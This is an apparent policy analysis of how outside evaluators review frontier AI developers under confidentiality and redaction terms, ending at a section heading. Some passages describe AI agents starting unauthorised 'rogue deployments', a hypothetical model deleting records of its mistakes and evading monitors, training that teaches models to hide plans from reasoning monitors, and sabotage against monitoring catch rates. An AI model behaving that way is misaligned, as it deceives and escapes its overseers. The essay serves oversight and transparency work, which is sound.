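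Evaluators often discover partway through their work that they need access they hadn't arranged. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing the company's tests for deception and similar behavior. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab's staff can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers may suspect the worst about an unexplained refusal, so OpenAI has a reason to refuse only when it can give a good explanation.

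The developer will also want to know who reads its material. Transluce employees each need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. A developer could misuse this power to exclude a critic, so an agreement should require it to give reasons for a rejection.

Some information is limited to a few people even within the evaluator's organization. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report but showed some of its own staff only a redacted version (METR, 2026). This reduced the number of people who could leak the details, but it also made fewer people available to check the work.

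Courts can override a private promise of secrecy. One of OpenAI's excerpts lets testers disclose what a law or court order requires if they try to limit the disclosure, seek a protective order or other confidential treatment, and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A more precise clause would set a deadline for telling the developer, such as three business days after a subpoena arrives. It would also specify who pays the lawyers, because a small nonprofit might otherwise hand over the documents to avoid the cost of contesting the subpoena.

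Another excerpt lets testers use confidential information only for their work for OpenAI. This stops them from passing a training method to a rival. Read literally, it also stops someone who has learned how OpenAI's agents evade monitoring from looking for the same weakness at another company. An agreement could let evaluators reuse general knowledge about how models fail, as long as they don't reveal where they learned it.

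Developers also want cooling-off periods, during which someone who has seen sensitive material may not do certain work for or at a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest disclosures in the rules for its November 2026 pilots. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), negotiators also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

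Such a ban could apply to a person or to a whole organization. METR placed six people inside Anthropic in October 2026, and a month later OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors. METR would need two separate teams if the ban applied to individuals. If it applied to organizations, METR would have to choose one company, and the public would lose an evaluator that can compare the two.

Confidentiality duties can have time limits. In one of OpenAI's excerpts, most end after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. Other evaluators could then learn from an old incident even if the developer still wanted to hide the training method that led to it.

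### When the company approved the report

METR dates its first partnership with developers to March 2023, when it tested GPT-4 and Claude. The tests were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, and METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

By 2025 evaluators were publishing reports, but OpenAI's testers needed its written approval to publish their research. Excerpts from its agreements also require that the use not be commercial and that it reveal no confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and gives METR's GPT-5 report as an example. According to Sato, none of the redactions in that report affected METR's conclusions.

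The power to approve a report goes further than those two purposes require. The published clause doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing, so the company could hold out for softer wording or delay a report until few people cared about it. This amounts to editorial control over the evaluator's public report. There is no sign that OpenAI abused this power with GPT-5, but METR had to write its report knowing that OpenAI could refuse permission.

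The definition of confidential information also restricts testers, because it covers anything they learn from a version of a model that the public cannot use on the proposed publication date. If OpenAI fixes a fault in an early version before release, the tester needs permission to describe the original fault. The tester also needs permission if OpenAI cancels the release because of the results, which is when the public might most want to know what the tester found.

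### METR's exercise with four companies

METR obtained different terms for a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. It looked at how the companies used AI internally, so the work was not tied to the release of a particular model. The exercise had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving.
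2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. Until it approved any, it could leave the exercise without public notice.
4. METR wrote one public report covering all four companies and sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date.

The companies could comment on the draft but had no right to approve it. METR made minor corrections and additions in response. It publicly concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. An approval clause like the one in OpenAI's contracts would have let a company block that statement.

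The companies could still have non-public details about themselves anonymized or removed. METR noted only the removals it considered important, and some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. METR stated that, apart from the exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, but it acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement.

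METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims, set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. The same concern influenced its decision to offer silent exit. Nothing in its account suggests that it reversed a conclusion to please a company. But evaluators are under pressure to keep developers happy, because there are only a few leading developers to study and each can invite a different evaluator. METR's refusal to accept payment does not remove this pressure, because it still needs access.

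### What silent exit gives and takes away

If METR had announced every withdrawal, outsiders would probably have assumed that a company left because of what METR had found. The company could hardly have defended itself without revealing confidential evidence. Some companies would therefore have declined to take part.

An invented example shows how the option to leave silently can make a company willing to join. Suppose a company sees a 20 percent chance that METR's private report will be damaging. A good public report is worth $5 million to the company. Leaving publicly after a damaging one would cost it $30 million, which is still better than letting METR publish the findings. If the company can only leave publicly, joining has an expected value of 0.8 × $5 million − 0.2 × $30 million, a loss of $2 million. If it can leave silently at no cost, joining is worth $4 million.

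Silent exit also makes a company's absence harder to interpret. Suppose ten companies join, two receive damaging reports, and both leave, while ten similar companies never join. The public report then omits 12 companies. The two that left have serious problems, and so, on average, do two of the ten that never joined. A reader can therefore put the chance of serious problems at any absent company no higher than one in three. If exits were public, the reader would know which two had left and could guess why. In Dye's model, sellers who stayed silent benefited from the same kind of doubt.

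The option to withdraw was more valuable to the companies because each could read its private report before deciding whether to approve anything, and so could leave because of the findings. No company could veto the public report, but each could keep its own confidential information out of it. The possibility of a withdrawal might also have made METR more accommodating, even if no company threatened one.

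An evaluator could reduce the secrecy by publishing how many companies began an exercise and how many finished it, without naming those that left. But there are so few leading developers that even an anonymous count might point to one or two of them.

Alternatively, the company could lose the right to leave silently just before it receives the private report. The public could then infer nothing about METR's findings from a silent exit, because the company would not have seen them. But a company that could not predict its result would again face the $2 million expected loss in the example. This rule is more practical when the company has another reason to take part, such as a law or a public promise.

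Evaluators also need a right to withdraw, since they may find they cannot do useful work with the access they have. The agreement should let them say publicly that they have stopped and, in general terms, why. Otherwise, a developer could keep advertising an evaluation that the evaluator had abandoned. If either side withdraws, the duty of secrecy should continue, and the evaluator should have to return or delete the developer's files by a set deadline.

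### The dispute over publication in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators examine them from within. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters reported that OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also pledged on September 12 to give them employee-level access.

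On October 13, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions. According to Stan's (2026) summary of the Reuters article, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

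Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its work. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decided on their own methods, findings and publications. It kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

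Anthropic's distinction has some logic, because a newcomer is more likely to misunderstand what it sees. But the distinction gives the least freedom to firms that have no record of publishing unwelcome findings about the company. In September, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays for the work, and Accenture runs the largest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A right to comment on drafts, like the one METR gave the four companies, would let Anthropic catch beginners' mistakes but not block a report.

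Two days after the Reuters article, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplied equipment and office space and could still require some redactions. Publicity may have encouraged these terms, but the talks had apparently begun to shift before Reuters published anything.

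OpenAI announced its own pilots on November 16, with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether AI models deceive their developers, and Goodfire analyzes what happens inside models. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request them simply because a finding is unfavorable.

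Apollo also agreed to publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or careless remark, and employees may speak more freely if they know that nobody will publish their words directly. But evaluators also learn in conversations about problems that nobody wrote down, and those are the hardest to establish independently.

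Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction could matter more than any redaction, because the model that mainly drove the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype, and Transluce could not publish what it learned about a model like that. Transluce will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gives someone outside management a chance to act on them.

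Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the program appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

### When a secret is also evidence of risk

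Developers have good reason to worry that evaluators working in their offices might learn secrets unrelated to their assignment and later reveal them to a competitor by accident. According to Reuters, negotiators discussed having company employees observe the evaluators, in addition to bans on working at two companies at once. Observation could prevent theft, but employees might be reluctant to speak frankly to an evaluator in front of a colleague.

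The developers' argument for confidentiality is partly about safety. Anthropic says that disclosing some information could help malicious actors and reveal sensitive facts about its computing power or training. Publishing a method that speeds up AI research would also help competitors develop dangerous capabilities sooner, so someone who wants AI development to slow down could reasonably prefer that the method stay secret.

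Evaluators say they may need commercially sensitive facts to judge the risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this conflict can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, a description of how a company trained a model might show whether the model learned to hide its intentions, but it might also show a rival how to train a better one. If the company alone decides whether evaluation matters more than secrecy, it can withhold the evidence for a conclusion without having to dispute the conclusion.

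Evaluators could publish their conclusions without the evidence, as financial auditors usually do, but auditors have accepted standards for checking accounts and AI evaluators do not yet. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A good score may show only that training taught the model to do well on the test. Even an honest, capable evaluator could misread such results, so other researchers need to see the evidence.

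On November 5, 2026, three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's new access, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

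The pace of Anthropic's research was an especially difficult test of the terms, because evidence about it could help rivals. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR was quite uncertain about AI's role. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside researchers who might favor a different one cannot examine it.

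A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information because doing so could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. A ban on company vetoes would not have changed the refusal, because Anthropic was withholding the information from a public body.

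### How actual terms compare with GovAI's proposals

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, led by researchers at the governance institute GovAI, proposed terms in September 2026, before the companies announced most of theirs.

| Issue | GovAI's proposal | METR at Anthropic | Transluce and Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of employees doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal | "Employee-like" | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on Transluce's further requests |
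| Duration | Continuous | Ongoing, according to Amodei's commitment | Six weeks for Transluce; four months for Apollo |
| Public reports | Detailed, at least every three months | METR publishes its risk assessments | One report from Transluce; two from Apollo |
| What the company may redact | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Any non-public information | Non-public or confidential information, but for Apollo not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
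| Disclosure of important redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The companies came closest to the proposal on disclosing redactions, perhaps because they give up little by doing so. They differ from it more on what they may redact. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a company with the right to redact all non-public information could remove nearly all the evidence from a report while leaving the conclusion intact. GovAI's narrower right would require the company to explain why a particular fact was sensitive.

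GovAI also proposes cooling-off periods, vetting and limits on what evaluators can take off the premises. These measures directly address developers' fear of rivals without removing non-secret information from reports. A company that accepts strict controls on evaluators' later work should have less need for broad control over what they publish.

Continuous access lets evaluators check whether a company has fixed a fault, but it may be harder to obtain because it exposes the company's plans to outsiders for longer. GovAI accepts periodic reviews as an interim measure, with further investigations after serious incidents. OpenAI's pilots could develop into such an arrangement, although so far the company has agreed only to specific assessments.

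### A sample clause

A publication clause can let the developer protect defined secrets while leaving the evaluator in charge of the report. The following wording is illustrative:

1. The evaluator alone decides the findings, conclusions and wording of its report.
2. The evaluator will send the developer a draft at least 10 business days before publication. Within five business days, the developer may correct facts and may require the removal of details that would reveal a trade secret, help someone defeat its safeguards or security, or violate a law.
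3. For each removal, the developer will identify one of these grounds and explain the likely harm to the evaluator in writing. Embarrassment, legal liability and disagreement with a conclusion are not grounds for removal.
4. The developer may remove no more than is necessary. The evaluator may substitute a more general description that does not reveal the protected detail.
5. The evaluator may publish the number of removals, the ground for each, and whether any is material, meaning that its absence could change a reader's view of a conclusion.
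6. A neutral expert, whom both sides appoint when they sign the agreement, will decide disputes within five business days. Until then, the disputed detail stays out, but the evaluator may publish the rest of the report.

"May correct facts" means that the developer can point out an error and provide evidence, but under the first paragraph the evaluator decides whether to change the text. Otherwise, a disagreement about what a test means could give the developer another way to gain editorial control.

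For example, an evaluator might report that a model deleted records of its own mistakes in 14 of 200 trials, and that the company's monitors noticed only three of the deletions. The developer might object that these figures are misleading and would help attackers. It can ask the evaluator to mention that the trials used unusually difficult tasks, but it cannot remove the result just because it looks bad. The neutral expert would probably allow the evaluator to publish the figures, since they reveal little about how to evade the monitors. The developer could remove a list of the commands that escaped detection, because that would show attackers what the monitors miss.

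If the developer could redact any non-public information, it could remove both figures without showing that they would help anyone. The sample clause would leave the developer more exposed to lawsuits, since a plaintiff could quote the published result. A developer worried about lawsuits should ask lawmakers for a use limit, because allowing redactions to avoid liability would let it hide the findings that matter most to people it might have harmed.

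Suppose the evaluator discovers that an unpublished training method rewards the model for leaving certain plans out of its written reasoning. The developer uses that reasoning to monitor the model, so the discovery is important evidence of risk. The method also makes the model much better at programming, and a rival could copy it from a two-sentence description. The developer may remove such a description from the report. The evaluator could still write that part of the training gave the model an incentive to hide its plans, and that the developer's monitoring is therefore less reliable than it appears.

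The evaluator should mark this removal as material, because readers who don't know the method cannot judge how strong the effect is or whether a proposed fix would work. If the developer argues that even the general description would reveal the secret, the neutral expert must decide whether a competent rival could reconstruct the method from it. The expert might occasionally agree with the developer, in which case the evaluator could publish only its conclusion about the monitoring and a statement that material evidence is missing.

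## Reviewing a safety case when the public version is redacted

An evaluator that tests a model can rely on its own results, but one that reviews a safety case judges the developer's argument, mostly from evidence the developer chose. Readers of a redacted safety case see even less, so they need someone who has read the full version to tell them whether the missing passages matter.

### The parts of a safety case

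A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a model is very unlikely to sabotage the company using it. It then presents evidence, which might include test results, monitoring records and past incidents, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim. The argument also depends on assumptions that it does not prove.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial of this kind of document, concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The report made three general claims about its main model, Claude Opus 4. The model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to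 the next. The report then applied these claims to nine ways sabotage might happen, such as poisoning the training data of future models. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has eight main claims, two of which have four subclaims each.

The claim about hidden reasoning assumes that Anthropic's training had not taught the model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. If a developer redacted one sentence about how it trained the model's reasoning, readers could not judge any of the evidence that came from that reasoning. They could still follow the argument if the developer redacted hundreds of pages of routine test transcripts.

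### How a two-version review works

In a two-version review, the developer gives the reviewer both the full safety case and the redacted version it plans to publish. The reviewer then publishes an opinion on the argument and on the cuts. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluator assessed the redactions in four ways:

- **Scope:** what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
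- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the company's public reasons.
- **Balance:** whether the cuts weighed the company's interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any cut was material to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The materiality test is too narrow as written, because a redacted passage can also be the reason a reviewer agrees with a claim. Readers need to know about such a passage just as much, since they cannot check it. METR went further than its test required and identified the redactions that were material to its assessment as a whole.

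METR also confirmed that the public version marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers know that the rest of the text has no hidden cuts.

### The pilot review of October 2025

METR started work on August 20, 2025, when Anthropic sent a draft to a small METR team. Anthropic supplied non-public evidence through existing internal material, written answers to METR's questions, and conversations with employees. The internal material included an unredacted draft of a critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team.

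METR also asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist of assumptions that METR expected to rely on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability. Another was that the model's written reasoning did not look misleadingly harmless. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm that it knew of no other information researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities.

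METR published the questions but could not publish the answers, so readers can see what METR thought was important but not which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

To test Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the checklist. This is weak confirmation, because few employees would know about everything the checklist covers in training, testing and monitoring.

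A follow-up question was more productive. Anthropic had at first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that Anthropic meant to mislead METR, but the mistake concerned the kind of assumption that much of the other evidence depended on.

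METR considered the redactions relatively small and justified. The redactions covered how Anthropic filtered data and trained its models, how the models differed across generations, and the status of internal research. Only two were material to METR's assessment: an estimate of the increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) used to train Opus 4, and a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers in the public version that it had shared this information with METR.

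METR could not directly verify the compute estimates. It agreed that the argument also covered Opus 4.1, but based that conclusion on redacted information. Readers who accept the conclusion are relying on METR's judgement, which relied partly on Anthropic's figures.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier draft of its review raised six significant and 17 minor issues, but only three significant and nine minor ones remained in the final version, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. A two-version review can therefore improve the public argument, which helps readers who never see the redacted passages.

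### Five redactions in March 2026

METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. One covered the February 11 draft, and the other a revised version that Anthropic supplied on March 3. The revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones.

The full report contained five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, each with a footnote giving a reason. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined the labels:

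| Anthropic's label | Number of redactions | METR's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property protection | 4 | Appropriate, although one passage was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property |
| Public safety reasons | 1 | "Public safety and operational security reasons" would be more appropriate |

METR corrected Anthropic's stated reason for withholding one passage from "public safety" to "operational security." "Public safety" suggests that Anthropic withheld it only for other people's benefit, but the company was also protecting itself. METR accepted all five cuts, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

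The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic's private explanations had a more visible effect, because METR withdrew or downgraded several criticisms after receiving them. For example, METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did, and it withdrew its objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause. Readers learned that an explanation existed but not what it was.

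Anthropic also told METR that its own experiments on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, which probably made the model look more capable of this than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. METR mentioned this in its review but did not assess whether the report should have included each thing Anthropic had told it in private.

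METR agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It was uncertain about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a reviewer working before release would not have.

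### What changed between the two reviews of May 2026

In May, METR published two reviews of another Anthropic document, the section on AI systems that automate research in its February 2026 risk report. The original review covered the section as METR received it, while the updated review accounted for corrections Anthropic was expected to make. METR recommended that readers use the original.

Both corrections concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which was the company's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had reported that none of the participants believed it could. But five had initially given less reassuring answers, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR considered it a significant issue that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

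The other correction concerned the word "modest", which Anthropic's report left out when it described the survey question. The survey had asked whether the model could replace a researcher within three months, given "modest" improvements to the software and tools around it. Leaving the word out made the result sound slightly more reassuring than it was. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* dropped both issues because METR expected Anthropic to fix them.

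Anthropic had not marked any redactions in this section for METR to assess. The survey questions and the details of the follow-up were in a separate document that Anthropic did not publish. METR noticed the missing word because it could compare the report with the questions. A reviewer with only the full report and a list of its redactions could not have made that comparison.

Both reviews agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. It saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees. It found no reason in them to think that anyone had strongly pressured the employees, but it had to trust that the summaries were accurate.

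### The August 2026 report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report under very different conditions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that October. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

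To review the section on automated research, METR had the private version and extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public and private versions of the report differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version described the increase as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from data in the private version that one leading indicator implied an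 acceleration factor of 1.97.

This difference could change a reader's view, because the company's policy uses a doubling in the pace of AI progress as part of its test for automated research. Someone who read only the public version would probably conclude that Anthropic was below that threshold, without learning that the company itself was unsure, as the private version shows. The public wording is defensible because the central estimate was just under a doubling, but the omitted doubt still seems material. Anthropic could have added that it might be wrong about the factor of two without revealing how it does its research.

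### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, requires a full outside review only when a risk report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. It must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with the conclusions.

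Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. Its chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps oversee the company) can each determine that a report is significantly redacted. This can be awkward, as the difference over the factor of two shows, because the redacted passage concerned how close Anthropic was to a threshold that helps trigger the review. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and recommended that it do so next time.

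When a full review takes place, the policy sets these terms:

- The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days.
- Anthropic may withhold text from the reviewer only to obey the law or preserve its legal rights, not merely because the text is sensitive.
- At least one reviewer sees each section, though Anthropic may divide the sections among specialists.
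- Neither the reviewing organization nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic.
- The reviewer assesses the adequacy of the information, the reasoning, any disagreements and ways to reduce the risk, and applies METR's four tests to the redactions.
- The reviewer must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish anything, including concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

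These terms are better for the reviewer than those of the earlier METR reviews, which Anthropic could veto, but they guarantee the reviewer only a report, not the records behind it. Anthropic expects only to "invest some time" in answering questions. If Anthropic had provided only the minimum these terms require, a reviewer might never have seen the survey questions that mattered in May.

### Other developers and the proposal for attestation

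The closest practice involving Google, Meta and OpenAI is the exercise METR ran with them and Anthropic in early 2026. But METR's statement about redactions covered only whether its evidence was missing from its own report, so readers couldn't tell from it whether a company had removed something important from its safety case.

Brundage and colleagues propose a broader arrangement in which the company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would read the auditor's full report. The company could publish a summary, and the auditor would attest that it was fair. If the company and the auditor disagreed about what to redact, an arbitrator or a standards body would decide.

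Attesting that a public summary is fair involves more than checking that each redaction is justified, because a company could have a good reason for every cut and still produce a summary that sounds more confident than the full report. An auditor attesting to Anthropic's public wording on the factor of two would have had to judge whether it gave the right impression, and might have insisted on an extra sentence about the uncertainty.

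### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims that its model will make fewer than one undetected attempt at sabotage a year, on average. The safety case is invented, as are its figures, and it has three premises:

1. The company will run the model in 1 million sessions a year.
2. The model attempts sabotage in no more than one session in 100,000.
3. Monitoring catches [redacted] percent of attempts.

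The first two premises allow up to 10 attempts a year, so the claim holds only if monitoring catches more than 90 percent of them. The developer has removed the actual catch rate because it does not want attackers to know it.

| What the full version contains | Undetected attempts a year | What the reviewer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring catches 97 percent | Up to 0.3 | "The conclusion requires a catch rate above 90 percent. We have seen the figure, and it is high enough." |
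| Monitoring catches 80 percent | Up to 2 | "The redacted figure is too low to support the conclusion." |
| Monitoring catches 97 percent, but the company tested it only on the kind of session that makes up two-thirds of use | Up to 3.5 | "The figure is high enough only if monitoring also works well in conditions the company did not test." |

The redaction is material in every row, even the one where the hidden figure supports the claim, because readers need that figure to judge the conclusion. Applied literally, METR's materiality test would not require a reviewer who agreed with the company to mention the 97 percent figure. Redacting the names of the systems the company monitors would not be material as long as the catch rate remained. The company could make the redaction harmless by publishing "more than 90 percent" instead of the exact number.

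In the last row, the figure is accurate, but the company has assumed that it applies to every session. The claim would hold only if monitoring caught more than 76 percent of attempts in the untested third of sessions. The reviewer can warn readers about this assumption without describing the untested sessions, since a description might show an attacker where to look.

Even a careful warning can sometimes reveal too much. In March 2026 METR reworded its description of one minor issue to disclose less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's, and told readers it had done so. A reviewer and developer could agree on standard phrases for such warnings before the review begins. One phrase should cover a material redaction that the reviewer cannot describe, and the reviewer should use it whether the hidden fact helps or hurts the developer. Otherwise readers would soon treat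 the phrase as bad news.

### Evidence that never reaches the full version

Suppose the 97 percent figure came from the best of four tests, and the developer left the other three out of the full version. The reviewer could approve every redaction and still endorse a false conclusion, because comparing the full and public versions would not reveal tests missing from both.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* considered the risk reports valuable for transparency but noted that they still relied largely on self-reporting. How much of this a reviewer can check depends partly on its budget. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that their lowest assurance level, at which auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The next level, at which auditors would verify most or all aspects of a safety case from direct evidence, might cost $1 million or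 more.

Interviews can uncover facts missing from a report. METR had the good idea of questioning employees who had not seen the company's answers, which made it harder for them to repeat an official account. But volunteers may be unusually loyal or critical, so a reviewer should also choose some interviewees itself, including staff who ran the tests and staff who objected to the conclusions. METR did much more interviewing in its later work at Anthropic, holding about 15 interviews over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

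Document requests work best when the reviewer knows what documents exist. The reviewer could ask for a list of every test the company began on a model, including those it abandoned, and then choose which results to read. In the example, the list would include four tests of the monitoring, where the safety case mentioned one. If a company refuses a request without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, and so treat the refusal as a reason to doubt the claim.

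A signed statement of completeness covers what the reviewer did not think to request. METR's checklist came close to this when it asked Anthropic to confirm that it had shared all essential information. A fuller version might read:

"We asked the teams responsible for training, testing and monitoring this model for any result, incident or internal objection that could weaken a premise of the safety case. We have given the reviewer everything they identified, including results we consider mistaken. The attached list names the teams we asked and the records they searched."

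The description of the search matters because an honest person can sign a false statement. Anthropic's first answer about the pressure on its model's reasoning was apparently sincere, and only further investigation showed that it might be wrong. A reviewer could use that description to see which teams the company had left out. A specific signed statement would also be easier to enforce than a general promise to cooperate, because the company could not easily claim later that it had misunderstood the question.

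Employees could check the statement with little extra work. Anthropic promises in its policy to share the final unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and METR asked the company to let employees read the checklist answers too. An engineer who had run one of the three missing tests would notice the omission at once, but the reviewer would learn of it only if the engineer was willing to report it.

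## Duties and checks that stop confidentiality from hiding risks

A developer may leave failed tests out of a safety case because it wants to release its model on time, not because it fears leaks. Confidentiality makes it less risky to be candid, but the developer still gains by hiding bad news from the evaluator.

In the earlier worked example, disclosing a bad test result cost the developer an expected $12 million in lawsuits and bad publicity, while withholding it carried an expected penalty of $4 million. Suppose a perfect confidentiality guarantee removes the $12 million, but there is a 30 percent chance that the evaluator's reaction will delay the release, which would cost $100 million. Disclosure still costs an expected $30 million, so the developer withholds the result. No confidentiality clause can reduce that figure, because evaluations are partly meant to delay unsafe models. Other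 rules have to make hiding the result harder or more expensive.

### Making companies justify their secrets

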